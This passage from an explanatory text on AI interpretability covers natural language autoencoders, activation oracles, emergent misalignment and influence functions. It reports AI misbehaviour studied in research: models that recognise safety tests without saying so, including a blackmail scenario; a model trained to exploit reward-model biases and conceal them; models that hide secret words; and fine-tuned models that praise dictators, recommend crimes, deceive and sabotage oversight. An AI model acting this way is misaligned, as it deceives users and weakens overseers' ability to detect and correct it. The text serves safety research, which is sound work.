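*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* raises the more general objection that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does. Suppose a text reads, "This state responds to words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news." The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from the first half alone, so the second half could be false without making the reconstruction worse. But a critic who wants to know why the model acted as it did is mostly interested in the second half.

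### How often the statements are false

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), Zhang and Turner found that the Opus 4.6 NLA's statements about the theme of a passage were plausible 64% of the time, compared with 28% for statements about a person or other named thing and 24% for statements about a detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading NLA texts for themes and giving more weight to statements that recur at neighbouring positions, because these are more often true.

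Anthropic also released NLAs for four open-weight models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge these NLAs' statements against the source text. It found 76–93% of the statements unsupported or contradicted. Given only the NLA text, the same judge could still pick the true continuation of the source out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. For example, one source reads, "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The NLA text correctly conveyed that the passage reveals someone's real name, but gave that name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

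These percentages don't directly measure faithfulness. A correct statement about a rhyme the model has planned but not yet written could count as unsupported, because the source text doesn't contain it. But people find errors so often in the statements they can check that a critic has little reason to trust the rest.

More training does not make false statements rarer. Their rate stayed roughly flat in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, though the researchers had expected it to fall. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three smaller models, false statements became more common as reconstruction improved.

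Zhang and Turner tested how much the starting guesses matter. They trained one NLA for the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way, and another starting from descriptions that they had asked Claude to make false. The second NLA scored 0.68 on reconstruction, against 0.70 for the first, although only 0.7% of its statements were plausible. For the first NLA, only 7.6% were plausible, down from 21% at the start of reinforcement learning. The false descriptions still usually quoted the last word of the source correctly, which probably accounts for much of the score. In a side experiment, an NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each description, the one about the last word, scored 0.67.

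Training does remove some kinds of bad text. In another run, Zhang and Turner started with descriptions that all ended with a demand to destroy Carthage. The demand disappeared within 100 training steps, probably because it used up limited space and was the same for every activation, so it carried no information about any particular one. A false name that varies with the activation can carry information, so training may keep it.

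In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed one specific statement at a time in texts from the released Qwen NLA and measured whether reconstruction got worse. Reconstruction got clearly worse for only about 2% of the statements. This figure is a lower bound, because the test also missed most cases of a topic that the activation was known to contain.

### Changing the training signal

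Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. After reading a text, the reconstructor does best by guessing in the direction of μ, the average of all the activations that fit the text. Its expected error is then

2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The average is zero, so the error is 2. If a text correctly narrows the direction to east or west, the average is still zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer's score does not improve.

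Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor receives both the text and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies midway between north and east, the text "east or west" rules out north. The verbalizer's reward is higher when its text makes the noise easier to remove.

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted, ordinary NLA | Unsupported or contradicted, Flow-NLA | Right continuation chosen, ordinary NLA | Right continuation chosen, Flow-NLA |
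|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 96.0% | 95.4% |

Flow-NLA texts are about as useful for prediction and contain fewer false statements, though most of their statements still fail the check. Lek and colleagues caution that automatic judges produced all these figures and that the training runs also differed in other ways.

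Dingeto's approach changes the model under study instead of the NLA. It adds simple predictors during training that reward the model for keeping chosen facts easy to read from its activations. A critic can then check the verbalizer's statements about those facts with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation directly. On a small model with 160 million parameters, the probe scored a true statement above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. When an adversary rewrote the texts to include false statements and still achieve good reconstruction, the probe's accuracy was 95%, while the ordinary model's probe fell to chance. However, developers have to choose the facts in advance, so the method would not help a critic find a motive that nobody had thought of.

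### Unspoken signs of recognising a test

Anthropic's auditors used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests without saying so. In one simulated test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one run of this test, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA text included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

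Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this systematically by picking 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each run and generating an NLA text for each. A language model graded the texts, and a run counted as "aware" if any of the 50 referred to a test. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of a sample of 186 texts.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports how often text explanations of a model's internal states indicated that it suspected it was being tested. The rate was 16% in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. It was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on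 seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

These rates depend heavily on the number of tokens sampled. If each of the 50 texts independently had a 0.35% chance of referring to a test, a run would have a 16% chance of being flagged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything.

The method also misses cases. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer runs than the model's own written reasoning did. Fifty tokens are a small part of a response several thousand tokens long, but even the NLA texts for tokens right next to an explicit mention of testing did not mention a test. The absence of such references is therefore not evidence that the model failed to recognise a test.

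Nobody can observe what the model really believed, so the researchers checked whether the rate moved as expected when they changed the conditions:

- It was generally higher in evaluations than in ordinary use.
- It rose when they adjusted the model's activations towards those from a prompt stating that it was being tested, and fell when they adjusted them the other way.
- It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote the questions from eleven evaluations to sound more realistic, though several of the differences were within the noise.

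*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* replies that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way. For example, one rewrite turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a casual message from someone who had just run a lab experiment. The change makes a test seem less likely, but it also removes the exam format.

I think this objection is a good reason not to use the word "belief", but a critic can still conclude that Opus 4.6 distinguished many tests from ordinary use without mentioning the difference. That makes its good behaviour in those tests less reassuring, though it doesn't establish whether the difference affected its behaviour.

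### Findings that researchers could confirm

NLA texts were easier to check when they pointed to something outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The texts repeatedly referred to the eventual language long before the answer began, and in one case they mentioned Russian before the user's only apparent cue, the word "vodka". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples.

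In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this account.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs as a source of hypotheses to check by other means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that this advice works less well in the cases where people need it more. Faulty training data leaves evidence that people can find, but a concealed goal in a production model may not.

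### Investigating a deliberately misaligned model

A harder test is to give investigators a model with a known hidden motive. The test used the version of Haiku 3.5 mentioned earlier, which other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the program that scored its answers and to conceal this. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such biases, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them.

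Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the investigator. It could question the target and, depending on the condition, use NLAs, sparse autoencoders or a search of the training data. To succeed, it had to discover that the target had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon, rather than just list odd habits.

Without access to the training data, investigators succeeded 12–15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other tools for reading the model's internals. In a typical success, the investigator got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and found NLA texts that linked the behaviour to known biases in reward models.

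NLAs also helped when the investigator could search all the training data. They didn't help when it could search only the collection containing the Oxford documents, because a search for "reward model" found those documents almost immediately. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits investigators found. They mostly helped investigators connect the habits to a common cause.

The comparison favours NLAs in two ways. The verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it already knew about the Oxford study and might have supplied some of that information itself instead of reading it from the activation. The researchers also changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it.

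The choice of layer is a bigger problem for anyone auditing an unfamiliar model. Each NLA reads one layer, and the successful one read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had found a feature for these biases. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the network, the position used for the main Claude NLAs, mentioned particular biases but never reward models. An auditor without the earlier research could easily have chosen the later layer and missed the motive.

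The essay *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* cites this failure in arguing that NLAs give up trustworthiness for expressiveness, since a simple probe can't invent a white jacket. The essay recommends trusting complex tools less, at least when nobody can check their answers, and complains that Anthropic's video about NLAs mentioned no limitations. A reader replied that what matters is whether one can test the particular claim, since simple tools had led the reader to two false conclusions about a small model. The reply fits the evidence better, because researchers could test the claim about translated training data even though a complex tool suggested it. But the reply doesn't help with claims that nobody knows how to test.

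### Readers trained on questions and answers

An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them. A critic can ask it about a property of interest directly, whereas the text from an NLA may not mention that property. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The oracles answered questions about a model's instructions, classified texts by properties such as sentiment, and predicted the words before or after a group of activations.

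They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to withhold information. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word but never output the word itself. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the models' internals. On a task involving hidden instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three of four auditing tasks.

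Oracles can also take little compute to train. One for an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on a single H100 chip, while the reinforcement learning stage of an NLA for a 27-billion-parameter model took 576 chip-hours (16 H100s for a day and a half).

But a question can suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether a model represents the user as Russian might say yes because of the question, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian unprompted has had no such cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles from NLA verbalizers and found that simple rewording changed their scores by about 10%. One oracle, explaining the model's answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, invented an unrelated reason about a memorable brand name. Training the oracles on only one narrow set of questions probably made such errors more common.

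Another problem, described in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), is that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and infer its answer from that text, as any reader could. A correct answer would then not be evidence of what the model had concluded. The secret-word test largely avoids this because the word never appears in the text.

### Content that does not go into words

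An NLA can describe only what its verbalizer can put into English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model cannot put some of the information in activations into words. For instance, a model with a backdoor may be unable to state the trigger even though other methods can detect it. They did not find this to be an obstacle in their audits, but they might not have noticed missing content.

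Dingeto measured a milder version of this problem in an artificial setting where the correct content was known. A probe could read certain facts from the activations with 55–72% accuracy, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time, even though they were easy to express in words.

The reconstruction score cannot show how serious such gaps are. A score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation unexplained, which could be noise or the one feature a critic needs. Probes and sparse autoencoders can find some of what an NLA leaves out, if the critic knows what to look for or can recognise it among the features.

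### How a state came about

An NLA text describes one moment of processing. It may mention both a user's phrase and the model's reaction without showing that the phrase caused the reaction. The verbalizer is also a black box, so nobody can trace a sentence to a particular part of the activation.

Karvonen and colleagues (2026), who edited prompts to find the causes of odd behaviour, also tested whether tools for reading activations help predict those causes. A language model read a conversation and estimated whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It did no better when it could also use an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. The result held for two target models and three families of predictor, and an overnight attempt to improve the prompts and settings made no difference.

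The tools usually described both the feature that an edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. The NLA texts stated the cause outright for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The predictor had to guess causes from concepts that appeared near each other, and misleading texts cancelled out the gains from helpful ones.

Translating internal states into text worked with the misaligned model because training had implanted one motive behind many habits, and a reader mostly needed to learn what that motive was. In an ordinary conversation, a reader can already see most of the relevant concepts in the transcript and needs to know which of them mattered. An attribution graph or an edited prompt is a better way to find that out.

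### Patterns spread over many positions

A goal or a mood may extend over a whole response, but an NLA explains one position at a time. It generates up to about 500 tokens for each activation, so a 10,000-token run could produce 5 million tokens of explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for runs longer than roughly 10,000 tokens. Agent runs are often longer, so a critic has to choose which parts to read.

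One proposed alternative is to average the activations first. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes preliminary experiments with turn-averaged sparse autoencoders, which are trained on a model's activations averaged over all the tokens in one user or assistant turn. If 50 features are active for each token, an ordinary sparse autoencoder gives 50,000 feature activations for a 1,000-token turn, while the averaged version gives 50.

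In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the turn-averaged features over the ordinary ones as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. Given only the features, it identified the correct turn among ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary ones, which often reflect particular words.

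Averaging also discards the order of the model's states and weakens brief ones. A state that appears at one token out of 1,000 contributes only a thousandth of the average. In the misaligned model, references to reward-model bias appeared most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, so a reading of the average over a long answer might well miss them.

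## Explaining a disposition that appeared during training

Researchers gave Haiku its hidden motive deliberately, but training sometimes produces a disposition that nobody intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the existing model further on a smaller dataset. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asks for help with a programming task and the assistant replies with insecure code. After this training, the model also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, for example by praising dictators or recommending crimes. They called this emergent misalignment.

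The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. They picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting, so 6% is the better guide to how the model usually behaves.

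### What the control datasets rule out

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI later added more comparisons in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training GPT-4o on correct and incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They repeated this with a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

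| Training data | Broad misalignment | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | None observed | Any fine-tuning on code has this effect |
| Insecure code for a security course | Largely absent | Insecure code has this effect whatever the context |
| Correct advice | None observed | Any fine-tuning on advice has this effect |
| Incorrect advice, helpful-only model | About as much as in the ordinary model | Fine-tuning merely wears away the training to refuse |

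The results of these comparisons vary by model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, using models trained on secure code as the baseline. But among 12 open-weight models, only the two largest instruction-tuned ones, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run. Nadaf found no sign of the expected difference in a 14-billion-parameter model, which gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version. The educational control is therefore good evidence about GPT-4o, but not about every model fine-tuned on insecure code.

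### Why one answer is not enough

After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money, and the first item on its list was robbing a bank. An attribution graph might show which features led to the word "bank". But someone deciding whether to release the model needs to know how the training changed it, and on which inputs.

Suppose the developer claims that fine-tuning changed only the model's advice about cars. The answer about the bank refutes this claim, but someone has to ask about money to get it. A faithful explanation of a different answer may not reveal the problem, as with the horse classifier's heatmaps. A more useful explanation would give the critic a reason to doubt the claim before anyone asked about money.

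### Comparing the two models' features

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on activations from the model's middle layer. They ran both models on 44 questions and calculated the change in each feature:

Δ = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

They took 1,000 features with large increases and tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations. They then kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

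The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to role-play prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, often in the style of a comically evil character. Suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Most of the other nine features concern sarcasm, satire or fiction.

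The change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, partly because the researchers had chosen the feature for its behaviour in many of the same models. Results from datasets that mixed good and bad examples are more informative. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the feature was already substantially more active, but the model scored 0% on the misalignment questions. Misalignment appeared on those questions when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming problems. That model scored 0% on the same questions, but other tests found that it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

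A critic who already knew about this feature could therefore have had an early warning. Wang and colleagues found it, however, using questions they knew would reveal misalignment. When they instead ranked features by how much they changed on the training data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone reading those hundred might well have become suspicious and asked the model about something other than code. But Wang and colleagues did not test whether, without the revealing questions, they could identify which features caused misbehaviour. They also note that theirs was an easy case, with brief training and an obvious change in behaviour.

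Some of the features that change may reflect only the subject of the training data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on benign data about the same subject, so that changes due to the subject cancel out.

Even a reliable warning of misalignment does not show what range of behaviour to expect. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Steering with a single feature did not reproduce the full pattern of behaviour of any of these models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and also found that models with the same score on Betley and colleagues' eight questions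 can be misaligned in different ways.

### Tracing the disposition to training examples

A critic can also ask which training examples produced the disposition. The most direct method would be to remove each example in turn and retrain the model, but this would cost far too much. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model:

influence of z on φ = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the list of the model's weights, φ is a number that measures the behaviour, and L(z, θ) is the model's loss on training example z. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases this loss fastest, so training on the example moves the weights the opposite way. H contains the second derivatives of the total loss, which measure how sharply the loss over the whole dataset rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The gradient ∇φ shows how the behaviour would change with the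 weights. A positive score means that counting the example more heavily in training would strengthen the behaviour.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, which is also our measure of how harmful it is. Training minimises the sum of ½(θ − y)² over four examples, three harmless ones with y = 0 and a harmful one with y = 4. The best θ is their average, 1, and H is 4. For the harmful example, the gradient of the loss is 1 − 4 = −3, so its influence is

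−1 × ¼ × (−3) = 0.75

This predicts that removing the example would reduce θ by 0.75, but retraining without it reduces θ by 1, to 0. Each harmless example has an influence of −0.25, and removing one raises θ by 0.33. The scores have the right signs and order but underestimate the changes, because the formula describes a small adjustment to an example's weight and removal is a large one.

Nobody can calculate H⁻¹ exactly for a model with billions of weights, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested the resulting estimates by retraining. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open-weight model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then removed a fifth of the examples and repeated the training 12 times for each method of choosing which examples to remove.

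| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | About 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | Almost 55% |

The scores contain information, because it mattered which fifth of the examples the researchers removed. But removing the most influential fifth left most of the misalignment in place. A critic could use this result to reject the claim that a few bad examples were responsible, and a developer could not expect to solve the problem by deleting those examples.

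The scores also don't show why an example matters. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for qualities such as subtlety, wrongness and overconfidence. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence. The scores also varied between models. For career and educational advice, the correlation between two models' scores was sometimes negative, while two runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75–0.85. A developer therefore can't assume that the examples that mattered most for an old model will matter most for its successor.

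Computing time is another limitation. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that influence functions took 1,161 seconds for 1,000 training examples. At that rate, a million examples would take more than 13 days. Those experiments used models with 7–8 billion parameters, and Paulo and colleagues' largest model had 14 billion, so we can infer little from these results about how much compute it would take to trace a frontier model's behaviour through its whole training data.

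Kowal and colleagues also worried that influence functions often select examples that merely share words with the test question, so they measured influence on an internal direction representing a concept, such as "evil", instead of on a particular answer. This gave better results but took just as long. A much simpler method, which only measures how strongly each example's activations point in the chosen direction, took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples and did about as well as influence functions in many tests.

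Paulo and colleagues could not have used their scores to predict the disposition, because they calculated φ from the misaligned model's answers to the revealing questions. A developer could run Kowal and colleagues' simpler method before fine-tuning, but would first have to think of checking programming examples for "evil".

### When the change appears

The course of training might offer another kind of explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout fine-tuning and compared each copy trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any significant loss of alignment. Its alignment then fell sharply. In five of the seven runs that produced emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided a significant loss of alignment while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. They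 conclude that emergent misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has largely learned the task.

Their own results suggest that the change may begin earlier. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, so the disposition was apparently already present but did not show up on the ordinary test. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also tried different learning schedules and found no strong examples of better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. The two findings are compatible, because a model stopped early may have a higher loss even if it can do most of the task.

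Nadaf looked for the change in the first update to the weights. He measured how much this update would raise the likelihood of misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions, relative to aligned ones. The first update on insecure code did this slightly more than the first update on the educational version. For individual groups of questions, the measurement had a correlation of 0.77–0.80 with how far the model's preferences later moved, over as many as 375 steps. However, an update on ordinary chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers more strongly than one on insecure code. The measurement can therefore help predict on which questions the model's preferences will change most, but not which datasets are dangerous.

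These studies help a developer decide when to test a model, but detecting the disposition in either the saved copies or the first update required asking about something other than code. A developer who tested only programming at every step would have seen the model learn its task and missed the disposition.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

According to Wang and colleagues, a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when it learns to predict text. Some of these characters are malicious or reckless. A model that produces insecure code may have learned only to write bad code, or it may have taken on a harmful character. The code is consistent with both explanations, much as the self-driving car's data was consistent with several reward functions. Strengthening an existing character may be an easy way for training to make the bad answers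 more likely, and it also strengthens the character's other habits.

The steering experiments and the written thoughts of some reasoning models support this account. After training that rewarded incorrect answers, these models sometimes mentioned taking on roles such as a "bad boy persona". The training gave them only a score for each answer, so they could not have copied the role from examples.

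Nadaf adds evidence from a model that had not yet been fine-tuned to misbehave. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical replies, telling it in one case that the speaker was reckless and in the other careful. The differences in its activations gave him a small set of persona directions. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the removal result doesn't separate what causes the misalignment to spread from what causes the bad advice itself.

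*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions of this kind form early in pretraining and can still steer the finished model. But changing the pretraining data about AI may not be enough to prevent misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models pretrained on different material about AI, and all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice.

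*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that a general evil persona is the wrong explanation of emergent misalignment. The researchers measured how far 822 questions from real users were from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the data received more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instructed the original models to be evil, harmfulness had no consistent relationship with distance.

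Changing the format of the training examples while keeping the content, for instance by turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by about half on average. In another experiment, removing a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on bad medical advice reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3% when the direction came from that same model, but raised them to 15.3% when it came from a model trained on insecure code. Removing a direction found in one model could therefore make another model more misaligned.

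The correlation is probably weaker for individual questions, because Li and colleagues averaged groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer that gave the best result. Distance also can't explain why the controls turned out differently. Wang and colleagues wrote correct and incorrect answers to the same questions, and only the incorrect answers produced misalignment. Yet both datasets are equally far from any new question if we measure distance from the questions alone, as Li and colleagues did in their main analysis. Distance may help predict where a disposition will appear, but something about the answers must determine whether it appears at all.

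Researchers have proposed other explanations as well:

- Li and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that broad misalignment is easier for a model to learn than misalignment confined to one task.
- Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that fine-tuning erodes alignment the model already had, since the models that were best aligned at the start lost the most. They acknowledge that these models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.
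- *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether the model loses its ability to keep different characters apart, instead of moving towards a harmful one. It proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving its answers in other roles, to see whether misalignment still appears.

Some apparent evidence about the mechanism may come from superficial properties of the data. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model's good behaviour with only 120 examples of secure code, which might suggest that the disposition is shallow. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reported almost immediate recovery at first, but traced much of it to differences in the length of training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

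Which of these accounts is right affects where a critic should test the model. If fine-tuning strengthens a general character, questions on any subject might reveal it. If distance from the training data matters most, questions that resemble that data are the best place to start, and good answers to distant questions are weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Forecasts made before training

Several studies in 2026 tried to predict dispositions from the training data. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) averaged the original model's activations over the data and added this average to its activations while it answered test questions. This took about 20% of the computing time needed for fine-tuning. For one dataset that looked harmless but made a model prefer pandas, the method predicted that the model would name pandas as its favourite animal 25.8% of the time. The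 actual rate rose from 13.4% before training to 30.0% after.

Other predictions were much worse. A model's preference for Ronald Reagan rose from 9.4% to 98.4%, but the method predicted only 22.0%. It also predicted that the preference for New York City would rise, but that preference collapsed. The researchers chose the strength of the added activations that gave the best result, which a developer could not do before training. The predicted rates of unsafe answers were almost identical for models trained on secure and insecure code, at 45.1% and 44.9%. However, the experiment was a poor test of emergent misalignment, because the model trained on secure code gave slightly more unsafe answers than the one trained on insecure code.

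*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. A forecaster estimated the probability that training a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given failure. The researchers measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions and tested the forecasts on the five most capable models, using datasets the forecaster had not seen.

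Their best method has a language model inspect the dataset and report any harmful patterns. Another step scores how consistently the data push a model towards each failure, and the highest score is used to estimate how broadly the data might cause misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines these scores with how often each failure usually appears and how often the original model already shows it.

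Given one case where the failure appeared and one where it didn't, this method gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Frontier models asked directly for a forecast did so 48–65% of the time. The size of the improvement depends on the measure. The new method's average squared error was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always forecasting 22%, the approximate share of test cases that led to a failure.

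The forecasts also did not clearly lead to better models. Chen and colleagues used them to remove suspicious examples from a collection of ordinary conversations, and models trained on the rest usually did better on the multiple-choice questions. But in simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, misalignment increased by 0.09 with this filtering and 0.13 without it, a difference within the margin of error.

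Unlike the other explanations in this section, such a forecast could have given a critic a reason to question a coding dataset before anyone trained on it. A developer could then use Li and colleagues' distances to decide which questions to ask first. The forecaster still needs a list of possible failures, and the 16 in the benchmark came from earlier research. Chen and colleagues suggest leaving some failures out when they build the forecaster, then checking whether its measure of broad misbehaviour still identifies the datasets that cause those failures.

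## Supporting claims about rare inputs and about all inputs

Developers often need to claim that a system never or almost never does something. They might claim, for example, that a car never drives on towards a pedestrian, or that a language model helps to plan an attack in fewer than one conversation in a million. No number of good examples can establish "never". Such claims need guarantees, or at least good estimates, about the system itself, whereas the formal guarantees that Mahmud and colleagues called for concern the critic's accuracy.

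### What failure-free tests can support

Suppose a tester runs a system on n inputs, drawn at random from those it will meet in use, and it never fails. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still give this result 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. A thousand failure-free runs support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the system fails less than 0.3% of the time. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million failure-free runs. The bound also applies only to inputs like the ones sampled, so no number of passed tests on levels like those the CoinRun agents trained on would have shown how they behave on different levels.

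An explanation of how failures happen can support a much lower estimate of the failure rate with fewer tests. Suppose a car fails to stop only if its camera and its radar both miss a pedestrian, and each misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the car fails in one of every 1,000 × 1,000 cases, or one in a million. In 100,000 tests, each sensor would fail about 100 times, which is enough to estimate its failure rate to within roughly 10%. The same tests would probably include no case where both failed.

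Without independence, the calculation becomes

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(radar misses, given that the camera missed)

Suppose half of each sensor's failures happen in heavy snow, which blinds both at once. The car then fails about once in 2,000 cases, 500 times as often as the estimate. If the radar missed every pedestrian that the camera missed, the rate would be one in 1,000.

Random tests are a poor way to check for independence. To show that the radar misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the pedestrians that the camera missed, the tester needs about 3,000 camera failures in which the radar worked. Collecting those takes 3 million tests, as many as the tester would have needed without the explanation. The evidence has to come from knowing how the sensors work or from deliberately causing camera failures, for instance by covering the lens.

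### Facts that guarantee an output

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of facts about an input that guarantees the system's output, whatever the rest of the input is. "Minimal" means that the guarantee fails if any fact is left out.

A program can find a set of facts that guarantees the output, with none that can be dropped, by starting with all the facts about the input and trying to drop each in turn. Each time, it searches for an input that matches the remaining facts but produces a different output. If such an input exists, the program puts the fact back.

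Suppose a car stops for a pedestrian or a dog, and the road has both. The program first drops the pedestrian from the explanation. The car stops on every road with a dog, so the program leaves the pedestrian out. If it also dropped the dog, the explanation would cover empty roads, where the car drives on, so the program keeps the dog. The explanation is "there is a dog". If the program had tried dropping the dog first, the explanation would be "there is a pedestrian". For a car that stops only when both are present, the program can't drop either fact.

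SHAP gave these two rules identical scores, but a critic can use their abductive explanations to tell them apart. The explanation "There is a dog" applies not just to the one case it explains but to every road with a dog on it, including roads with no pedestrian.

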